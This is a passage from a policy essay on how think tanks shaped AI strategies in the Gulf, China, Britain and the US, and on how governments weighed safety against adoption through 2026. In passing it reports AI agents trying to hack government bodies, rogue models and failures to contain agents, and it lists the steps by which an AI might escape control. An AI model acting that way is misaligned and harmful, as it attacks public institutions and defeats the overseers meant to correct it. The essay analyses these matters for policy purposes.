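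The study assumes, without testing, that directives replaced competition. A published strategy doesn't show whether several consultancies or officials fought over its contents, and the researchers had no drafts or interviews. Their account of Bahrain is also inconsistent, since they list its strategy among the six and later say the country has no comprehensive one.

Albous and colleagues found that the Gulf strategies share most of their ethical principles with the EU's AI Act, and took this as a sign that global standards are gaining influence. But the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia published their strategies between 2018 and 2020, before the European Commission had proposed the Act. The similarity more likely comes from common sources, such as the international lists of AI principles already circulating at the time.

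EU law requires human oversight and accuracy in high-risk AI systems, while the Gulf documents mostly give general guidance. In 2024 the six Gulf states issued four new strategies or sets of guidelines and added only one AI provision to their laws. Companies and universities had some say in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but civil society had little anywhere in the region.

### Scholars, state institutes and rules in China

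Leaders set the direction in China too, but researchers know more about the debates below them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel in papers from 2023 and 2024. Events and Communist Party ideology determine the broad concerns. Scholars, state-linked institutes, companies and journalists then argue over what to do. Party and state bodies, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, choose among the ideas and write the rules.

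Some ideas can be traced from their source to the final rules. The technology company Tencent promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and the regulator used it in its 2022 rules on AI-generated images, audio and video. In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules for generative AI that would have required its output to be true and accurate. Scholars and companies objected that developers couldn't guarantee this. The final rules, issued in July, instead asked developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted systems they didn't offer to the public.

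This resembles the softening of a proposal in Washington, with a few differences. Many of the Chinese institutes belong to the ministries they advise. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for example, is part of the industry ministry's system and tests companies' AI products. Experts could dispute how to control generated content but couldn't publicly dispute the Party's right to control it. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in 2023, and another group published one in 2024, but neither had become law by the end of 2025.

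Sheehan's papers are about rules, and China's main push for adoption came later. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines, which cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are more than 70% use of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The name follows "Internet Plus", an idea that Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, promoted as a delegate to the national legislature before the premier took it up in 2015. A company can therefore act as a policy entrepreneur in China, although Ma did so from a position within the state.

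It is much harder to establish who contributed what to AI Plus. The government published no outside submissions, and no drafter has given long interviews as Dean Ball did. Results are also hard to check because, according to Iida and colleagues, the government shares limited information about its initiatives and data on deployment is restricted. They think China's 8th-place ranking probably understates its abilities.

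### What applies outside Washington and London

Ready-made text seems to be useful to officials everywhere, and more so where they have less help. Ball dropped a section on agriculture because he lacked good proposals, but he could tell which proposals were good. A ministry without specialists may take whatever arrives first. Personal access also matters everywhere. Blair met Peter Kyle privately in London and meets heads of government abroad, where fewer people may be able to overrule a leader he has persuaded.

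Other features of the American and British cases depend on having many institutes with different funders. An institute that loses an argument in Washington, as the Institute for Progress did over federal land, can go to another agency, to Congress or to a state, whereas in a country where one leader makes the decisions it has to wait for him to change his mind. Rival institutes also check each other's claims, as critics did within days of TBI publishing its £37bn estimate.

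Private funding doesn't guarantee competition in policy advice. A country with one large, privately funded foreign adviser and no domestic critics has hardly any competition.

Evidence of a think tank's influence is easier to get in countries with many independent institutions. Researchers could test TBI's influence in Britain because freedom of information law gave them access to emails and the working groups published reports. In Ethiopia and Kenya, the accounts come mainly from former employees who talked to journalists. This probably makes foreign institutes look more powerful than they are, because local officials and professors who shaped the same documents have no former colleagues describing their role to reporters in London.

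A government could remedy much of this by publishing who drafted its strategy and who paid them. Oxford Insights could encourage this by adding the disclosure to its 69 indicators, which would give at least Uzbekistan a reason to comply.

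## What think tank influence means for safety priorities

Most of the think tank work described so far promotes the use of AI. A government that takes this advice may also change its safety priorities, meaning the weight it gives to preventing harm from AI. Such harms range from wrong decisions about people's benefits to catastrophes caused by misuse or loss of control.

Officials have limited time and money, so a successful campaign for adoption may crowd out safety. Safety may instead advance when someone ties it to national security or competitiveness, as the drafters of the US AI Action Plan did with research on controlling AI. Or events may matter more than policy entrepreneurs, in which case institutes mostly supply the wording after a shock they did not cause.

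| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Safety bodies lose money or legal backing as adoption plans advance | Both grow together |
| Attachment | Work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime survives, while work on bias and rights doesn't | Safety measures pass without a security or economic argument |
| Events | Policy changes soon after a shock, whoever is lobbying | Similar shocks have different results, depending on who was ready |

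A government could also react to a shock, keep the parts of safety its security agencies want and drop the rest. That would fit all three, so the most useful evidence is what each government dropped and who had a proposal ready beforehand.

### The 2023 summit and the first safety institutes

Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, though no accident had prompted it. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, and several people used the attention they drew to warn about where the technology was heading.

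The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI". In May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Daniel Castro notes in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers and executives. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the three company heads that month and announced the summit in June. Hogarth became chair of the government's new AI taskforce, and Matt Clifford, who later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, helped prepare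 the summit as Sunak's representative.

TBI also proposed a national laboratory named Sentinel to research and test safe AI, in a paper by Blair and William Hague published six days after Sunak announced the summit. But the government had already promised £100m for its taskforce in April, so TBI can't have been the source of that idea. The paper is more useful as evidence against the claim that promoting adoption crowds out safety, because an institute known for promoting adoption asked for both in the same document.

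At the summit, the taskforce became the UK's AI Safety Institute and the US government announced an institute of its own. Advocates visibly influenced who staffed the British work and what it covered. They were also helped by Sunak's hope that Britain would become the home of AI safety regulation, a motive based on national advantage. The explanation that events drove policy is weakest here, because every large economy saw ChatGPT arrive but only Britain responded with a summit on safety.

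### New names in 2025

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to eWeek, its aim in 2023 had been to study all the risks of AI, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of it. The government now ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah's select committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also said publicly that the institute's work wouldn't change. That is consistent with ruling out work on bias only if the institute had already been doing little of it.

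The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* combined security with adoption by announcing a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for growth. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to the safety institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It argued that frontier models, the most capable ones, are themselves a security risk because of their cyber vulnerabilities.

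Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main contact in government for testing. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, saw the core mission continuing under a new name and credited this to support from both parties.

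MacKenzie was mostly right about testing. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and Britain's institute kept growing too. Both bodies should have shrunk if adoption had displaced safety work.

The attachment account fits much better. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the American change as a move from safety to security. Germany began with security when its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to set up an AI security institute, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). Neither Kyle nor Lutnick cited a think tank when explaining the new names. Think tanks had helped put the testing of advanced models on the agenda, and ministers then decided which harms were worth testing for.

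### Washington after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This was an unusual focusing event because nothing had gone wrong yet. The company had announced that its own product was dangerous, and some people dismissed this as publicity.

Britain's institute helped to settle what Mythos could do. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites the institute's finding that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. The advocates of 2023 could not have known about Mythos, but a testing body they had argued for was available when officials needed someone other than Anthropic to test the model.

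The effect on the Trump administration was quick. David Sacks, until recently the president's AI adviser, had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", and officials had pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken AI safety bills. By early May, Platformer reports, the White House was considering government review of new models before release, an idea Trump's team had mocked when Biden was president. Officials also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120.

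Dean Ball, who had drafted the AI Action Plan, and the lawyer Kevin Frazier published their proposal on 5 May. They argued that the president probably could not legally force companies to submit models, but that existing agencies could run a voluntary testing period. Two days later, Loesel (2026) took up the idea in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that opposes licensing. Four weeks after the proposal, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

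| | Ball and Frazier's proposal | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Timing | Two or three weeks before general release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Who judges the models | CAISI, a civilian body | The National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Tests | Publicly disclosed | Classified |
| Help with defences | From the civilian cybersecurity agency's emergency fund | From several agencies, including a Treasury-led centre for fixing software flaws |

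In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Frazier calls the White House's draft similar to his own proposal. The proposal could plausibly have influenced the draft, and Ball had contacts among the drafters. But *The New York Times* had reported the White House's interest in a review system before the proposal appeared, and CAISI was already testing models by agreement. The features that would have distinguished the proposal, open tests and a civilian tester, didn't survive.

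OpenAI also wanted a civilian agency to do the testing, and it published its own blueprint for federal rules on the day Trump signed the order. *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the company preferred CAISI to the NSA, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right". The NSA stayed in charge, but *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the drafts by the lobbying firm BGR, records that the final version added the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, to the officials to consult.

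A phone call nearly stopped the measure. Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled when executives were already flying to Washington. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks had called the president that morning, worried that voluntary review would harden into licensing and help China. The opposing side reportedly included the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures in Trump's movement also sent a letter calling for mandatory tests.

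Trump signed twelve days later. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that senior aides had persuaded him he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely. The main change was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30. BGR says some in the industry had wanted 14. A reaction on the forum LessWrong, in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, calls the result both a mistake and a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" inside the administration.

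Mythos explains why Trump's officials wanted an order in May 2026 and not a year earlier, but not why the order barely addressed other dangers. The classified tests measure a model's cyber capabilities, and the order provides for no tests of whether a model discriminates, helps someone make a biological weapon or resists human control. The attachment account predicts this narrow focus. The proposal also fits the crowding-out account, since Ball and Frazier recommended voluntary testing partly as the option "most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table".

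### Export controls and a secret framework

Trump's lawyers wrote in the order that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that this ruled out an AI regulator modelled on drug regulation, but that the rest of the section laid the groundwork for one.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic could not block only foreign users, so it withdrew both models worldwide. A legal technology firm with developers in Canada sued, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, that the models returned on 1 July.

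People disagree about whether this was a safety measure. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a dispute over a flaw that adversaries might use to get round Fable's safeguards. The institute sees a broader trend in which security agencies, rather than open politics, decide who may use the best models. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that nobody was very worried about the flaw. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic since the company insisted on limits to military use of its models, and the Pentagon was fighting in court to label the company a supply chain risk.

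OpenAI's experience two weeks later is a partial test of whether the feud explains the government's treatment of Anthropic. The government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, then allowed a general launch in July. Officials had no comparable feud with OpenAI, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. The feud may still have played a part, since Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request. But OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic, so refusing would have been risky.

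Ball criticised all this on 26 June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. He was ten days from starting work at OpenAI, whose model was one of his two examples. But he had made the same criticism when Trump signed the order, so the new job probably wasn't the reason for it.

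Ball had already published an alternative. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that laws on frontier AI cover large developers as organisations rather than particular models or uses. That would need an act of Congress, and Commerce officials instead chose a power they could use the same day. Kingdon's rule that a solution must be ready before the policy window opens seems incomplete, because think tanks had several solutions ready and officials chose the one that was already law.

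The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, according to Conner, it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether companies could share models with foreign governments. Some secrecy is reasonable, since published tests would help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers would know whether the rules applied to them.

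Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. His earlier article for it, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, points out that a president could give one party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. Nobody has reported that happening, but a secret process would make it hard to show that it hadn't.

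The Trump administration promised to clear away AI rules but ended up with more control over releases than Biden had. It is difficult to call this either crowding out or a victory for the institutes that had asked for public standards, independent testing and limits on official discretion. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes it mainly as a continuation of Trump's usual way of governing, with broad discretion and few rules.

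### London and Washington in September 2026

In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of failing to act responsibly and warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Over the following weeks, reports emerged that AI agents, which act on computer systems with little supervision, had tried to hack government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. American companies had built the agents. The two governments faced the same events within a few weeks of each other, so comparing them tests the events account better than studying one country could.

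Andy Burnham, Britain's new prime minister, told the United Nations that elected governments must take the fundamental decisions about AI. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global principles on transparency and safety. Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham's model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed common principles and then applied them at home.

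Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was much less interested in the second step. He said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

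John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the owners but doesn't face a ban. Narayan's reassurance about infrastructure will no longer hold if the government's AI plan succeeds in supplying the missing data centres and power. Neither argument applies to models that companies train in California and sell in Britain.

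British officials can test those models only if companies agree. Koopman reports that Anthropic, which had signed the 2025 agreement, declined to give the AI Security Institute access to its latest model before release. MPs called Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on 13 October about whether such testing should become compulsory.

The United States went in the opposite direction. Trump told the United Nations that his country would encourage AI, "not rein it in". On 29 September he signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Leading technology companies signed a separate accord on regulating themselves, which Trump called "morally binding" (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*). The vice president praised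 the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

CAISI had to change its name again, and NIST's page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new term also makes it harder to campaign for a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners had been using the word to mean a future AI that could escape human control, but in federal documents almost the same word now covers AI in general.

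The shocks raised the subject in both capitals, but neither government responded with a law that binds developers. Britain had well-prepared advocates in ControlAI, and ministers had already promised to consult on a law for the most powerful models. Burnham's government had a problem and a possible remedy, but no minister who wanted the bill. In Washington, by contrast, the treasury secretary and the security agencies had their own reasons to act after Mythos.

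### Which harms count

Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of AI safety. Coxon warned of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%.

Castro replied in September that there is no empirical basis for such a number. He argued that extinction requires a chain of assumptions: AI must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection and then overcome every remaining barrier. He compared the fear with earlier ones about particle colliders and self-replicating machines.

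Castro is right that nobody can calculate the figure from past cases. But a long chain of steps doesn't by itself make the outcome very unlikely. If each of the five steps had a 63% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 10%, which is Hubinger's figure. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. The dispute is about how likely each step is, and the lack of data counts equally against a confident estimate near zero. Castro also wrote that researchers had seen AI agents behave unexpectedly in controlled environments, although Conner had referred in August to a series of hacking incidents by rogue models.

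Other critics think the urgent harms are already happening. Breese discusses Coxon's warning alongside a false AI intelligence report that could have escalated into war, and alongside evidence linking AI use to poor mental health. Current harms also include failures in public services, such as the wrongful arrests that civil rights groups cited in their comments on the American plan.

Castro adds that slow adoption or a pause would also harm people, because better AI could improve health care and give safety researchers better tools. TBI makes a similar case to finance ministries.

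These harms differ in who measures them. Security institutes now test for cyberattacks and weapons, and think tanks publish yearly figures, however shaky, for the savings a government forgoes by adopting AI slowly. The British institute's remit included bias in public systems in 2023 but dropped it in 2025, and Clifford left the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed ombudsman out of his plan. A minister who asks officials for the latest numbers will therefore get them for security risks and forgone savings, but not for bias. This is the best evidence of crowding out, although the adoption campaign and the security agencies probably share the responsibility.

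### Two coalitions in Congress

Castro's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in November 2026, describes two majorities that might form in Congress. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite against the technology companies, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon have begun to do. Castro expects them to favour data centre moratoriums, development pauses, strict limits on children's use of AI and heavy taxes on AI companies. Pragmatists in both parties, whom Castro prefers, could instead agree on faster adoption in health, education and transport, with sensible safeguards, money for safety research and support for CAISSI.

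He was answering a memo by Third Way, a centrist think tank close to the Democrats, which had placed itself between "Reckless Optimists" and "Reactionary Pessimists". He complains that a debate about guardrails leaves out what government should do to spread AI's benefits.

That is fair, but Castro's map has no obvious place for Third Way's other position. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models. It calls for decisions to block a model to be temporary and reversible, and for rules light enough that smaller competitors can comply. It answers the objection that this would give government a veto over new models by saying that the veto "is already the status quo". Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Neither paper replies directly to Castro,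 but together they make the argument that supporters of stricter rules would give him, which is that the government already decides which models can be released, and the choice is whether it does so under a law.

Support for binding tests doesn't follow Castro's line either. Bannon asked for them in his letter and Third Way wants them too, though the two agree on little else. Even OpenAI wants mandatory safeguards of some kind. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI's policy team had been stockpiling proposals since August for release after the midterm elections, including "speed limits" for the most powerful systems and a plan to call data centres "AI compute campuses". Chris Lehane, who runs the effort, called the election a "portal from one era to the next", which describes what political scientists call a policy window.

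The details of a company's proposal deserve more attention than its support for rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's review of OpenAI's June blueprint, finds that OpenAI had worked out how to override state laws far more fully than how to measure danger or who would measure it. If Congress passed the override first, state rules would stop applying to companies before federal ones could work. OpenAI funds another of the institute's projects, so the review is also weak evidence against the idea that its grants buy praise.

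### Building safety into adoption

Safety doesn't have to compete with adoption if officials make it a condition of buying and using a system. In July 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) proposed that the US government contract only with AI and cloud companies that assess risks before training and releasing models, run strong internal audits and secure their systems. This needs little new law, because the government can set terms for what it buys. The Trump administration did so in 2025, when it required the AI it buys to be free of ideological bias.

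For example, the department could test TBI's proposed tool for sorting disability claims before buying it, by running it on several thousand old claims whose outcomes are already known. Suppose people with mental health conditions made 35% of those claims but 55% of the ones the tool put at the back of the queue. There might be an innocent reason, since such claims can need more evidence. But officials could ask the supplier about it while they were still free to buy something else, and before anyone had waited longer for money. They would also need to repeat the test after each major update, because a new version may sort claims differently.

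Incident reporting would let agencies learn from each other's incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that companies' voluntary reports have proved insufficient after the failures to contain AI agents. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more information about the systems companies use internally. In Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. CAISSI has published practices for incident readiness, according to NIST, but they concern the training and evaluation of models. A council that finds its benefits chatbot giving wrong advice still has no obvious place to report it.

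Reporting works only if people expect to benefit from it. An official who reports a fault may embarrass a minister, and a supplier that does so may lose its next contract. Ball and Frazier saw the same problem with testing and wanted the cybersecurity agency to protect what companies tell it as carefully as it protects reports from independent security researchers.

The power to stop a system matters both for frontier models and for AI tools in public offices. For frontier models, Conner points to two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to settle who can restrict a model and how. Just Security published a simple argument for making such rules compulsory, which is that a voluntary scheme can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". An agency that uses an AI tool needs a named person with the authority to switch it off, a contract that lets the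 agency do so without paying for years of unused service, and a set level of error at which that person must act.

White House rules already require American agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI systems, but the agencies' reports on most of these systems are incomplete. A purchasing officer could enforce the rules more easily than an inspector could, by withholding the final payment until the test results arrive.

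An agency can switch off an AI tool only if it still has people who can do the work without it. An office that has kept its experienced caseworkers can return to its old process within a day, working more slowly but safely. The job cuts behind TBI's £37bn estimate would probably remove many of the people who would have to take over. A finance ministry that counts the full saving has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that the agency can't turn the system off.
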